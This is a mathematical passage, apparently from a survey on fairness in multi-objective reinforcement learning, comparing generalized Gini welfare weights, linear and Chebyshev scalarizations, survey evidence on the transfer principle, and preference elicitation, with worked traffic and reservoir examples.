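Since the axioms do not fix the weights, a designer has to choose how steeply they fall from the worst value to the best. Suppose that the crossing with four roads has two more timing plans. Plan E has the expected return vector (10, 10, 8, 2) and plan F has (6, 6, 6, 4). Plan E lets 30 cars through in all and plan F only 22, but the worst-served road gets twice as many under F. After sorting, F is 2 higher at the lowest rank, 2 lower at the next, and 4 lower at each of the top two. So F wins exactly when

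$$w_1 > w_2+2\,(w_3+w_4).$$

### Families of weights

One rough guide to steepness is Yager's orness measure. For four weights that halve from rank to rank, it is

$$\tfrac13\left(1\cdot\tfrac{4}{15}+2\cdot\tfrac{2}{15}+3\cdot\tfrac{1}{15}\right)=\tfrac{11}{45}\approx 0.24,$$

about midway between the minimum, at 0, and the mean, at 0.5. A designer can pick an orness and look for weights that have it. Many lists do, however, and they can disagree. The weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0) both have an orness of 0.2, and neither list ever increases. The first selects plan F by 4.6 to 4.2, and the second selects plan E by 5.2 to 5.0.

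Maximum-entropy weights remove this ambiguity. The designer chooses the list with the greatest entropy $-\sum_i w_i\ln w_i$ among those with the chosen orness, which spreads the weight as evenly as that orness permits. Solving with Lagrange multipliers gives an $\ln w_i$ that is linear in the rank, so each weight is a constant $r$ times the one before it. Any orness between 0 and 0.5 gives an $r$ between 0 and 1, so the weights strictly decrease. For four roads and an orness of one third, $r$ is about 0.66 and the weights are about (0.42, 0.28, 0.18, 0.12), close to the evenly spaced (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

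Halving weights, a common choice in reinforcement learning, are the case $r=1/2$. The weights (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) in the earlier examples are halving weights. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains policies on preference feedback from several teachers, uses halving weights to score how well the learned compromise serves the teachers jointly. It treats the score as a diagnostic and leaves open the normative question of which welfare function to choose.

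Quantifier-based weights start from a phrase such as "most objectives". The designer draws a curve $Q$ that rises from 0 to 1, where $Q(t)$ is the score of a policy that fully satisfies a share $t$ of the objectives and completely fails the rest. The $i$-th lowest value then has the weight

$$w_i = Q\!\left(\tfrac{n-i+1}{n}\right)-Q\!\left(\tfrac{n-i}{n}\right).$$

With $Q(t)=t^2$, for example, satisfying half of the objectives scores only a quarter. The weights never increase from the worst value to the best if $Q$ is convex, meaning it gets steeper as $t$ grows. *Elliptical Distributions-Based Weights-Determining Method for OWA Operators* (2018) covers these weights and a different method, which takes the weights from a bell curve over the ranks. Bell-curve weights are symmetrical, so their orness is always 0.5, and they favour the middle values. They may suit a panel of judges whose extreme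 marks look unreliable, but they give no priority to the worst-off objective.

The same formula is used in economics, where Aymeric and Magdalou (2024), in *Does the Gini index represent*, call it the extended Gini approach. They study the single-parameter family $Q(t)=t^{\eta}$, due to Donaldson and Weymark. Setting $\eta=1$ gives the mean, $\eta=2$ gives the weights of the classic Gini index, and as $\eta$ grows the result approaches the minimum. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) identifies the Bonferroni index as another special case of the GGF. The Bonferroni welfare function averages the running means, which for plan E are 2, 5, 6.67 and 7.5.

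| Family | Weights, worst value first | Orness | Plan E | Plan F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.50 | **7.50** | 5.50 |
| Evenly spaced | (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.33 | **6.20** | 5.20 |
| Single-parameter, η = 2 | (0.44, 0.31, 0.19, 0.06) | 0.29 | **5.88** | 5.13 |
| Bonferroni | (0.52, 0.27, 0.15, 0.06) | 0.25 | **5.29** | 4.96 |
| Halving | (0.53, 0.27, 0.13, 0.07) | 0.24 | **5.20** | 4.93 |
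| Single-parameter, η = 3 | (0.58, 0.30, 0.11, 0.02) | 0.19 | 4.78 | **4.84** |
| Minimum | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | **4** |

Within the single-parameter family, the preferred plan changes at $\eta\approx 2.9$.

The families also behave differently as the number of objectives grows. With ten objectives, the worst value has 512 times the weight of the best under halving weights, 19 times under $\eta=2$ and 10 times under evenly spaced weights. Under halving weights, listing every objective twice can reverse a decision. With two objectives, (3, 9) scores 5 and beats (4, 6), which scores 4.67. With each value listed twice, (3, 3, 9, 9) scores 4.2 and loses to (4, 4, 6, 6), which scores 4.4. Under the single-parameter family, listing every objective twice leaves scores unchanged, because a given share of the list, such as the worst half, gets the same total weight however long the list is. This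 is a good reason to prefer the single-parameter family when the number of objectives depends partly on how the designer chooses to list them.

### Whether people accept the transfer principle

Decreasing weights commit a designer to the Pigou–Dalton principle, and economists have tested whether people agree with it. Amiel and Cowell (1992) gave a questionnaire to 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany. One question compared the incomes (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) with (1, 5, 6, 10, 13), which differ by a transfer of one unit from the middle person to the second-poorest. The principle implies that the second list is less unequal, but only 35% of the students judged it so. When another question described such a transfer in words, 60% agreed that it reduces inequality.

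Jancewicz, in *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, asked 132 Polish students the same questions and found 38% and 55%. She then interviewed some of those who had given puzzling answers. Most had not noticed that the numbers involved a transfer. Several liked the even spacing of the first list. The transfer disrupts that spacing and widens the gap between the poorest person and the next poorest. One student accepted the principle in general but made an exception for this case.

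*Attitudes towards risk and inequality* (Amiel and Cowell, 2000) reports that people reject the transfer principle less often when the comparison involves the extremes of the distribution. Aymeric and Magdalou compared five studies that used the same set of questions. Between 10% and 26% of respondents answered every question as the principle requires, but 54% to 80% accepted a transfer from the richest person to the poorest. Fewer, 33% to 58%, accepted one between the second-poorest and the middle person.

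Aymeric and Magdalou ran their own web experiment in January 2021 with 1,028 people, a sample representative of the French population in gender, age, employment and income. Each participant compared 40 pairs of five-person income distributions that differed by a one-unit transfer. In four further test questions, one of the two distributions gave everyone the same income. Participants picked the distribution after the transfer as less unequal in 38% of comparisons, picked the one before it in 20%, and saw no difference in 42%. They got only 62% of the test questions right, so some of the low acceptance probably reflects confusion or inattention. Among the 448 people who passed all four tests, acceptance rose to 52%:

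| Transfer | More equal after | No difference | Less equal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the richest to the poorest | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| To the poorest, from someone other than the richest | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| From the richest, to someone other than the poorest | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Between people in the middle | 39% | 42% | 18% |

The abstract's statement that up to 60% reject standard transfers fits these figures only if "no difference" counts as a rejection. That answer is compatible with a GGF that allows equal weights at neighbouring ranks, but not with one whose weights strictly decrease. The answers support a large weight on the worst-off but give little support for fine distinctions between the middle ranks.

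Aymeric and Magdalou also fitted a value of $\eta$ to each of the 448 participants. The median was 2.04 or 2.23, depending on the fitting algorithm, which is close to the Gini index's value of 2. The model with rank weights fitted about 70% of participants better than one that adds up a concave function of each income. Values of $\eta$ varied widely, with a lower quartile of 1.3 to 1.4 and an upper quartile of 5.1 to 6.3. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the median participant would choose plan E and at least a quarter would choose plan F. The single-parameter formula can't represent all of the disagreement between participants, because its weights can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay level. When the researchers estimated the points of the curve separately, only 10% to 36% of participants, depending on the method, had weights that never increased from poorest to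 richest.

These estimates have a more serious limit for reward design. Every comparison kept total income fixed, so the answers cannot show how much of the total a person would give up for equality. For example, the weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the nearly flat (0.265, 0.255, 0.245, 0.235) rank all vectors with the same total identically, because the second list is a mixture of the first and the mean. The fitted $\eta$ distinguishes people with these two sets of weights only by assuming the power formula. Plans E and F differ by 8 cars in total, so choosing between them depends on the trade-off between total and equality, which the experiment did not measure. The participants also judged inequality, and someone may agree that a transfer reduces inequality without thinking that it improves the outcome.

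### Learning the weights from choices

A designer can instead ask the person in charge to choose between concrete outcomes and infer the weights from her answers. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2019), in *Incremental Elicitation of Rank-Dependent Aggregation Functions based on Bayesian Linear Regression*, illustrate the benefit and risk of this approach with two objectives and the 101 options (0, 100), (1, 99), ..., (100, 0). Suppose the person gives the lower value a weight of 0.6, so that (50, 50) is best with a score of 50. If she prefers (40, 60) to (20, 80), her weight on the lower value must be at least 0.5. Since (50, 50) is best for every such weight, this one answer is enough to find it. But if she gives the opposite answer by mistake, a method that treats answers as final will recommend (0, 100) or (100, 0), which score 40, the lowest of all the options.

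Their method keeps a probability distribution over the weights and updates it after each answer, allowing for mistakes. At each step it finds the option with the smallest maximum expected regret, where regret is the score the person would lose by choosing that option instead of a rival. The person then compares this option with its strongest rival, and the process stops once this maximum expected regret falls below a threshold. In the example, after a mistaken first answer and five correct ones, the method recommends (47, 53), which scores 49.4. For fair decisions, it can ensure non-increasing weights by learning the coefficients of the Lorenz form, which only need to be non-negative.

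Bourdache and colleagues tested the method on 50 random problems, each with 5 criteria and 100 Pareto-optimal options. About a dozen questions reduced the regret to below 3% of its starting value. With noise that made 26% of the answers wrong, the method recommended the best option in 50% of the problems, against 36% for a method that treats answers as final. A computer generated all the answers by drawing a hidden weight vector and adding noise, so the test measures how well the method recovers rank weights from someone who has them. It is a substantial assumption that real people have such weights, given how few of the French participants had non-increasing weights throughout.

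*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020) extends the approach to problems with about $2^{99}$ feasible solutions, several million of them Pareto-optimal, which is too many for any program to compare every pair. *Minimax Regret Approaches for Preference Elicitation with Rank-Dependent Aggregators* (Benabbou, Gonzales and colleagues) applies the minimax-regret criterion to OWAs and their weighted extensions. *A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion* (2022) fits the weights to solutions the decision-maker has chosen before, which suits an organisation with records of past decisions.

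### Units decide which objective is worst

Suppose a reservoir controller supplies water to farms and electricity to a town. Policy X delivers 50 million cubic metres and 30 gigawatt-hours, and policy Y delivers 40 and 35. With weights of 0.7 on the lower value and 0.3 on the higher, X scores 36 and Y scores 36.5. Electricity is the worst-off objective under both policies, and Y scores higher because it delivers more electricity.

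Converting electricity from gigawatt-hours to terajoules (1 GWh = 3.6 TJ) changes the vectors to (50, 108) and (40, 126). Water is now the worst-off objective, and X wins by 67.4 to 65.8, even though the policies' actual outcomes haven't changed. Linear weights also depend on units, but the designer can divide the weight on electricity by 3.6 to restore the original ranking. Rank weights can't be corrected this way because they aren't tied to particular objectives.

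Each objective's zero point also matters, because adding a constant to just one objective can change which objective is worst. Bourdache and colleagues therefore assume that all the criteria are on the same scale before their method begins.

### Normalised values and regrets

A common reply is to express each value as a fraction of the distance between the worst attainable value $m_i$ and the best attainable value $M_i$:

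$$u_i=\frac{v_i-m_i}{M_i-m_i}.$$

Rescaling each objective by its attainable range removes the effect of its unit and zero point. If the range is 0 to 100 for water and 0 to 50 gigawatt-hours for electricity, policy X becomes (0.5, 0.6) and policy Y becomes (0.4, 0.7). X then scores higher, 0.53 to 0.49, whatever units are used.

But the ranking now depends on the two reference points. Suppose engineers find a third policy, which produces 100 gigawatt-hours and leaves no water for the farms. The range for electricity doubles, so X becomes (0.5, 0.3) and Y becomes (0.4, 0.35). Y now ranks first, with a score of 0.365 against 0.36 for X. The new policy scores only 0.3, so nobody would choose it, but adding it to the options reverses the ranking of X and Y.

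The reference points are also costly to find, since each best attainable value is the solution of a separate single-objective problem. An agent that estimates the range from its own experience keeps changing its criterion as it learns. Fixed reference points, such as a legal minimum and a contractual target, avoid both difficulties, but then somebody has to defend the chosen figures. (The scaling of rewards in language-model training raises the same problem.)

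The ordered weighted regret of Ogryczak, Perny and Weng applies the rank weights to the regrets $M_i-v_i$, with $w_1$ on the largest, and the preferred policy has the lowest total. This helps when one objective has a low maximum. Suppose a side road can clear at most 3 cars and a main road at most 20. Plan K clears 3 and 12, and plan L clears 2 and 14. With weights (0.7, 0.3), K wins on values by 5.7 to 5.6, because the side road counts as worst off even at its maximum. The regrets are (0, 8) for K and (1, 6) for L, so the main road is now the worst off, and L wins with the lower total, 4.5 against 5.6.

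But regrets measured in cars still have a unit. If the designer divides each regret by the attainable range, taking 0 as the worst attainable value, K again has the lower total, 0.28 against 0.32. Each regret becomes $1-u_i$, so the largest regret belongs to the lowest normalised value. The ordered weighted regret is therefore $1-\mathrm{GGF}_w(u)$, and minimising it gives the same ranking as applying the GGF to normalised values, with the same dependence on reference points. Neither formula can be used to determine whether losing one car in three on the side road is worse than losing two in twenty on the main road, because that depends on the drivers.

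### Objectives of unequal importance

Even on a common scale, a GGF treats all objectives as equally important, an assumption Siddique and colleagues state explicitly in their 2020 paper. If one road leads to a hospital and another to a shopping centre, a GGF gives the same score to (4, 6) and (6, 4), although most people would want the hospital road to have the 6.

Multiplying the hospital road's value by its importance before sorting can lower its priority instead of raising it. With weights (0.7, 0.3) and values of 4 for the hospital road and 6 for the shopping road, one more car on the hospital road adds 0.7 to the score and one more on the shopping road adds 0.3. Doubling the hospital road's value changes the vector to (8, 6), so the shopping road now ranks as worst off. One more car there adds 0.7, while one more on the hospital road adds 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

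Torra's weighted OWA keeps importance separate from rank. Each objective has an importance $p_i$, and the importances sum to one. The designer also chooses a curve $F$ that rises from 0 to 1, where $F(t)$ is the total weight on the worst-off share $t$ of importance. After sorting from worst to best, let $P_k$ be the combined importance of the $k$ worst-off objectives. The value at rank $k$ then has the weight

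$$F(P_k)-F(P_{k-1}), \qquad P_0=0 .$$

With equal importances this is an ordinary OWA, and with $F(t)=t$ it reduces to linear weights. The curve for the classic Gini index is $F(t)=2t-t^2$. Suppose we use this curve, and the hospital road has an importance of 0.75 and the shopping road 0.25. If the hospital road has 4 and the shopping road 6, their weights are 0.9375 and 0.0625, and the score is 4.125. If the hospital road has 6 and the shopping road 4, the shopping road is now worse off and has a weight of 0.4375, the hospital road has 0.5625, and the score rises to 5.125.

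The result is the same as listing the hospital road three times and the shopping road once, then applying the Gini weights for four objectives to (4, 4, 4, 6) and (6, 6, 6, 4). An objective's importance can therefore be read as the number of users behind it. In the second case, moving one car's worth of capacity from the better-off hospital road to the worse-off shopping road adds 0.4375 to the score and subtracts 0.5625. The transfer lowers the score, which violates the ordinary Pigou–Dalton principle. That is reasonable if a unit on the hospital road benefits three times as many people, but the designer can no longer claim the standard fairness properties without qualification.

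In reinforcement learning, Yu, Siddique and Weng (2023) studied preferential treatment, in which some users are entitled to better results and the others are still treated equally. Qian and colleagues (2025) extended this work to compromise solutions. In multicriteria decision-making, a compromise solution is an available outcome as close as possible to an ideal one that would give every objective its best value. Importance is easier to apply to shortfalls from the ideal than to raw values, because multiplying a shortfall by its importance makes an objective look worse off. If both roads could reach 10, the hospital road at 6 has a shortfall of 4 and the shopping road at 4 has a shortfall of 6. Doubling the hospital road's shortfall makes it 8, so that road ranks as worst off and keeps its priority. The ranking still depends on the ideal values.

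Siddique and colleagues (2026) point out that both methods require the designer to know the preferential weights in advance. Their single-network method lets users choose weights afterwards, but its formal objective applies the weights to ranks, in descending order. A user who puts 0.7 on the hospital road and one who puts 0.7 on the shopping road therefore supply the same sorted list. Users can adjust how strongly the weights protect the worst-off objective, but they cannot use them to prioritize a particular named objective.

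## Which Pareto-optimal policies linear and rank-based weights can reach

In the traffic example, some linear weights do select plan B. With weights of 0.4 on the north and west roads and 0.1 on each of the others, plan B scores 6 and plans A and C each score 5.8. But a designer would be unlikely to choose these weights without already knowing that north and west are the roads at risk. In other problems, no linear weights select the balanced policy, even if the designer knows the value of every available policy.

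### When every policy is deterministic

Suppose a task with two objectives has three deterministic policies, with expected return vectors (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The designer has ruled out random choices, perhaps because operators must be able to reproduce every decision. All three policies are Pareto-optimal. With a linear weight of $\lambda$ on the first objective and $1-\lambda$ on the second, they score $10\lambda$, $10(1-\lambda)$ and 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so no linear weighting selects (4, 4). A GGF with weight $w_2$ on the better value scores the first two policies $10w_2$ each and the third 4, so it selects (4, 4) whenever $w_2$ is below 0.4.

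A value vector that is optimal for at least one choice of linear weights is a supported solution. A Pareto-optimal vector that is optimal for none, like (4, 4) here, is unsupported. On a graph, all vectors with the same linear score lie on a straight line, and maximising the score means pushing that line outwards as far as it can go while still touching an available point. Since (4, 4) lies below the line through (10, 0) and (0, 10), it is never the last point touched. The vectors with the same GGF score as (4, 4) lie on a line that bends at the diagonal. For weights (0.7, 0.3), this line runs from (4, 4) to (13.3, 0) and (0, 13.3), so both extreme policies lie inside it and score lower.

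*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that when only deterministic policies are available, every policy that maximises a sum with positive linear weights is Pareto-optimal, but some Pareto-optimal policies may maximise no such sum.

Linear weights can also fail to choose among supported solutions. Perny and colleagues describe a decision process with the 1,024 vectors $(x, 1023-x)$. Equal linear weights give all of these vectors the same score, and any other linear weights select either $(0, 1023)$ or $(1023, 0)$. Every GGF with strictly decreasing weights selects $(511, 512)$ or $(512, 511)$.

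### When policies may be random

If the agent instead tosses a fair coin at the start of each episode and follows the (10, 0) policy on heads and the (0, 10) policy on tails, its expected return vector is (5, 5), which Pareto-dominates (4, 4). Biased coins give every other point on the line segment between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Any weighted average of attainable expected return vectors is also attainable, so these vectors form a convex set.

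The coin toss requires the agent to remember the result for the whole episode. A stationary policy cannot do this, because its action probabilities depend only on the current state. Averaging the action probabilities of two stationary policies does not usually average their values. For example, suppose there is a single state with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. "Stop" gives (0, 10) and ends the episode, while "continue" gives (1, 0) and returns to the same state. Always stopping has value (0, 10), and always continuing has value (10, 0). Continuing with probability 1/2 has value of only about (0.9, 9.1), because the policy usually stops early. Continuing with probability 10/11 has value exactly (5, 5).

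Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this always works in a discounted problem with finitely many states and actions. The values of stationary stochastic policies form a convex set, and they trace the contrary belief through more than a decade of papers. One of their two proofs uses $d(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected return vector is the sum over all $(s,a)$ of $d(s,a)$ times the reward vector for $(s,a)$, so it is linear in these counts. The counts only have to be non-negative and satisfy linear equations that balance visits into and out of each state, so averaging two valid lists of counts gives another valid list. The stationary policy that produces a given list takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$.

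Qiu and colleagues prove that, for episodes of fixed length, the set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) uses the same property for discounted returns and locates the Pareto-optimal vectors on the polytope's boundary.

The results above and below assume the welfare of expected returns. Under expected welfare, a coin toss between two policies scores the average of their scores, so it can't beat the better of the two. With weights (0.7, 0.3), a policy that returns (4, 4) in every episode therefore still beats the coin toss, although its expected return vector is unsupported and the coin toss Pareto-dominates it in expected returns. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* adopts expected welfare to avoid calling a policy fair when every episode is unfair. A designer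 with the same aim cannot rely on these results.

### Linear weights behind every GGF optimum

When the attainable set is convex, every GGF optimum is also optimal for some linear weights. The proof uses the permutation form of the GGF. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of attainable expected return vectors, and let $\Lambda$ contain every permutation of the GGF weights together with all weighted averages of those permutations. For weights (0.7, 0.3), $\Lambda$ consists of all pairs $(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$ with $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 0.7. For a fixed vector $v$, the sum $\lambda\cdot v=\sum_i\lambda_i v_i$ reaches its minimum over $\Lambda$ at one of the permutations, so

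$$\mathrm{GGF}_w(v)=\min_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\lambda\cdot v .$$

Both sets are convex, closed and bounded, and von Neumann's minimax theorem then allows the maximum and the minimum to change places:

$$\max_{v\in\mathcal V}\,\min_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\lambda\cdot v=\min_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\,\max_{v\in\mathcal V}\lambda\cdot v=m .$$

Let $v^*$ be any GGF optimum, and let $\lambda^*$ be linear weights that attain the minimum on the right. Then

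$$m=\mathrm{GGF}_w(v^*)\le\lambda^*\cdot v^*\le\max_{v\in\mathcal V}\lambda^*\cdot v=m ,$$

so every term is equal and $v^*$ maximises the linear score with weights $\lambda^*$. If all the GGF weights are positive, so are all the components of $\lambda^*$, since each is an average of GGF weights.

So when policies may be random, a GGF reaches no expected return vector that linear weights could not also reach. But the designer would have to find $\lambda^*$ first. By its definition, $\lambda^*$ is the member of $\Lambda$ for which the best attainable score is lowest, and that depends on what the environment allows. Suppose that one policy yields (10, 0), that a second favours the other objective, and that the agent may mix them. With GGF weights of (0.7, 0.3) throughout, the optimum and its linear weights change with the second policy:

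| Second policy | GGF optimum | Score | Linear weights λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (0, 20) | (6.67, 6.67) | 6.67 | (2/3, 1/3) |
| (0, 30) | (0, 30) | 9 | (0.7, 0.3) |

In the last row, raising the worse-off objective by 1 unit lowers the other by 3 units. This trade increases the GGF only if the loss is less than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 units, so the GGF-optimal policy leaves the first objective at 0.

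Even a designer who knows $\lambda^*$ may not get the GGF optimum from a standard solver. In the first row, equal weights give (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) the same linear score of 5, so a solver that maximises this score could return any of them. A solver that returns a deterministic policy will return (10, 0) or (0, 10), each of which has a GGF score of 3.

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the same difficulty when the aim is to maximise the minimum. In its example, which has one state and three actions, the best policy takes each of the first two actions half the time. Solving for the least favourable linear weights gives the correct max-min value, but the deterministic policies that are optimal for those weights always take the same action and do not attain that value. The paper adds a regularising term to recover the right policy.

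Lu and colleagues give an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent is equally likely to stay or move whichever action it takes. The actions give rewards of (1, 5) or (5, 1) in the first state and (10, 1) or (5, 2) in the second. Starting from the first state, three of the four deterministic policies are Pareto-optimal, with values of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). With linear weights, the optimal value is (4, 8.5) when the weight on the first objective is below 1/6, (6.5, 8) when it is between 1/6 and 1/2, and (12.5, 2) when it is above 1/2. Stochastic policies are optimal only when that weight is exactly 1/6 or 1/2, although nearly all the Pareto-optimal policies in this problem are stochastic.

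For the GGF weights (0.7, 0.3), the optimum is (7.25, 7.25), which the agent attains by taking the (1, 5) action in the first state with probability 7/8 and always taking the (10, 1) action in the second. The matching linear weights are (1/2, 1/2), but they give every mixture from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2) the same score. If the linear weights are slightly too high on the second objective, the agent gets (6.5, 8), which is nearly as good as the optimum with a GGF score of 6.95, but an equally small error towards the first objective gives (12.5, 2), which scores only 5.15.

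Lu and colleagues remove the ties by adding a bonus for randomness, the entropy of the action probabilities at each step, to every component of the reward. With the bonus, each choice of positive linear weights has a single optimal value, which changes smoothly with the weights. But the bonus also changes the problem, and a large one lowered the final performance of a simulated hopping robot. The designer also still has to find linear weights that match the GGF.

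### What rank weights miss

Rank weights also leave some Pareto-optimal policies out of reach. Suppose that two policies are on offer, with values (10, 1) and (5, 7). Linear weights select (10, 1) once the first objective has more than 6/11 of the weight. Under a GGF, (5, 7) leads by

$$(5w_1+7w_2)-(w_1+10w_2)=4w_1-3w_2 ,$$

which is positive whenever $w_1\ge w_2>0$. No GGF therefore selects (10, 1), and allowing mixtures doesn't change this, because (5, 7) remains available and still scores higher. The Lorenz vectors are (1, 11) and (5, 12), so (5, 7) Lorenz-dominates (10, 1). Whether this is a defect depends on the objectives. If they are two equally deserving users, nobody should want (10, 1). If the first is patient safety and the second is staff convenience, (10, 1) may well be right, and a GGF is the wrong tool.

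A harder case to defend arises with the deterministic values (5, 5), (2, 12) and (0, 20). None of them Lorenz-dominates another, since their Lorenz vectors are (5, 10), (2, 14) and (0, 20). Under a GGF they score

$$5,\qquad 12-10w_1,\qquad 20-20w_1 .$$

The vector (2, 12) scores at least as high as (5, 5) only if $w_1$ is at most 0.7, and at least as high as (0, 20) only if $w_1$ is at least 0.8. No GGF weights meet both conditions, so the choice jumps from (0, 20) to (5, 5) as $w_1$ rises past 0.75. A designer who wants a compromise between equal shares and the highest total can't get it by adjusting the weights.

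A GGF can miss policies for the same reason linear weights can. It is a weighted sum of Lorenz components, so it can miss a Lorenz vector that lies below the line between two others. For example, the reward vector (2, 12) has a worst value of 2 and a total of 14, so its Lorenz vector is (2, 14). At the same worst value, the line between the Lorenz vectors (5, 10) and (0, 20) has a total of 16. Linear weights on the original values also miss (2, 12), because the second objective is never the lower one in this example and the two formulas therefore coincide.

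Mixtures remove this second gap. Choosing (5, 5) with probability 0.4 and (0, 20) with probability 0.6 gives an expected return of (2, 14), which Pareto-dominates (2, 12). Each Lorenz component is the minimum of several sums, and so is concave. This makes the Lorenz vector of a mixture at least as high in every component as the same mixture of the original Lorenz vectors. Therefore, in a finite decision process with stochastic policies, every Lorenz-optimal expected return vector is optimal for some GGF with positive, strictly decreasing weights. It may still tie with other vectors. At weights (0.75, 0.25), every mixture of (5, 5) and (0, 20) scores 5, so no GGF weights make (2, 14) the only optimum.

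With stochastic policies, linear weights reach every Pareto-optimal expected return vector, and GGFs reach exactly the Lorenz-optimal ones. With deterministic policies, each method can select a vector that the other cannot. Only a GGF selects (4, 4) in the first example, and only linear weights select (10, 1).

### Criteria that reach every Pareto-optimal policy

The Chebyshev distance reaches all Pareto-optimal policies, whether or not random choices are allowed. The designer sets a reference point $z$ slightly above the best attainable value of each objective and picks the policy that minimises the largest weighted shortfall,

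$$\max_i\ \lambda_i\,(z_i-v_i) .$$

A given Pareto-optimal vector can be reached by making each objective's weight inversely proportional to the vector's shortfall on that objective, so that all its weighted shortfalls are equal. Any vector with a score equal to or lower than the target's must then be at least as good on every objective. Because the target is Pareto-optimal, only the target meets this condition.

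For (5, 5), (2, 12) and (0, 20), take the reference point (6, 21). The shortfalls of (2, 12) are 4 and 9, so the weights are 9/13 and 4/13. It then scores 36/13, while (0, 20) scores 54/13 and (5, 5) scores 64/13. With reference points one unit above the best value on each objective, the examples compare as follows when only the listed deterministic policies are available:

| Target | Alternatives | Linear weights that select it | GGF weights that select it | Chebyshev weights that select it |
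|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (10, 0), (0, 10) | none | $w_2<0.4$ | e.g. (1/2, 1/2) |
| (10, 1) | (5, 7) | $\lambda_1>6/11$ | none | e.g. (7/8, 1/8) |
| (2, 12) | (5, 5), (0, 20) | none | none | e.g. (9/13, 4/13) |

Chebyshev weights also give finer control when policies may be random. Qiu and colleagues consider two actions with values (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Under equal linear weights, all mixtures of the two actions score the same, and under any other linear weights, only one action is optimal. Under the Chebyshev distance with a reference point close to (0.8, 0.8), the best probability of the second action is about $\lambda_1$, so a weight of 0.3 on the first objective gives roughly (0.38, 0.62). Every GGF with strictly decreasing weights selects (0.5, 0.5).

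The plain Chebyshev distance has a flaw, which another example of theirs brings out. Suppose that two actions are worth (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2), with a reference point of (0.9, 0.8). With weights (0.9, 0.1), both have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.09, so a solver may return the second action although the first dominates it. The augmented Chebyshev distance breaks such ties by adding a small multiple of the total shortfall:

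$$\max_i\ \lambda_i\,(z_i-v_i)+\rho\sum_i(z_i-v_i),\qquad \rho>0 .$$

Every minimiser is then Pareto-optimal, because a dominating vector would have a smaller total shortfall and no larger maximum. If $\rho$ is small enough, the criterion still reaches every Pareto-optimal vector in a finite set or a polytope. In the example with (2, 12), that vector still ranks first for any $\rho$ below 3/13.

However, each Chebyshev weight is tied to a specific objective, so the designer must again decide in advance which objective needs protection. A method that can select any Pareto-optimal policy can also select the most lopsided one. That range helps a designer who wants to examine every trade-off before choosing. The GGF can select fewer of these policies, which is the reason to use it when the designer wants a guarantee about inequality.

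### Whether the convex coverage set contains a GGF optimum

Many algorithms learn a set of policies for different linear weights and leave the final choice to the user. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes two sets they could aim for. In the guide's terms, the convex hull contains every policy that is optimal for some linear weights, while a convex coverage set needs only one optimal policy for each choice of weights. With finitely many states and actions, a finite coverage set always exists, even if policies can be random, but the convex hull is usually infinite. In the two-state example of Lu and colleagues, the policies worth (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) form a coverage set.

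In their paper on learning a set of fair policies with a single network, Siddique and colleagues claim in Proposition 4.1 that the convex coverage set contains a policy with the highest GGF score among all available policies. Their proof fixes one permutation of the GGF weights, which turns the GGF into a linear score, and the coverage set contains a policy that maximises this score. The same holds for every other permutation, and from this they conclude that the coverage set contains a GGF optimum.

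That last step does not follow. The argument gives one policy for each permutation, and these policies may differ. A GGF optimum must maximise the score under its own least favourable permutation, and maximising the score for a single permutation does not ensure this. The proof also equates the GGF with the linear score for the chosen permutation, but the two are equal only for vectors whose values are in the matching order.

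The opening example shows that a coverage set can miss the policy with the highest GGF score when only deterministic policies are available. The linear weights (0.7, 0.3) select (10, 0), and the reversed weights select (0, 10), each with a linear score of 7. These two policies form a coverage set, and each has a GGF score of 3. The policy worth (4, 4) has a GGF score of 4, but no linear weights make it optimal, so it belongs to no coverage set.

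When policies may be random, whether the proposition holds depends on how the coverage set is defined. The set {(10, 0), (0, 10)} still contains an optimal policy for every choice of linear weights, so it is a coverage set in the usual sense. But it lacks the mixture (5, 5), which now has the best GGF score, 5, so the proposition fails under that definition. Siddique and colleagues instead include every solution that is optimal for some linear weights, which the guide calls the convex hull. This set contains (5, 5), and the minimax argument proves the proposition for it, although the published proof does not.

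The error may be explained by a remark before the proposition, where Siddique and colleagues write that the GGF can be expressed as a maximum over linear functions, although their formula correctly has a minimum. The proof would work for a maximum, because a policy that is optimal for the best permutation would be optimal overall. Other parts of the paper fit the corrected reading better. One figure shows mixtures of deterministic coverage-set policies that are fairer than any single deterministic policy, and Siddique and colleagues acknowledge in the limitations section that linear preference weights may miss concave regions of the Pareto front.

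The distinction matters when picking the policy with the highest GGF score from a finite coverage set. Suppose there are four objectives and four policies, each of which gives 10 to a different objective and 0 to the rest. Under the weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), every policy scores 1, but choosing among them uniformly at random scores 2.5. Under halving weights, each policy scores 0.67 and the random choice still scores 2.5.

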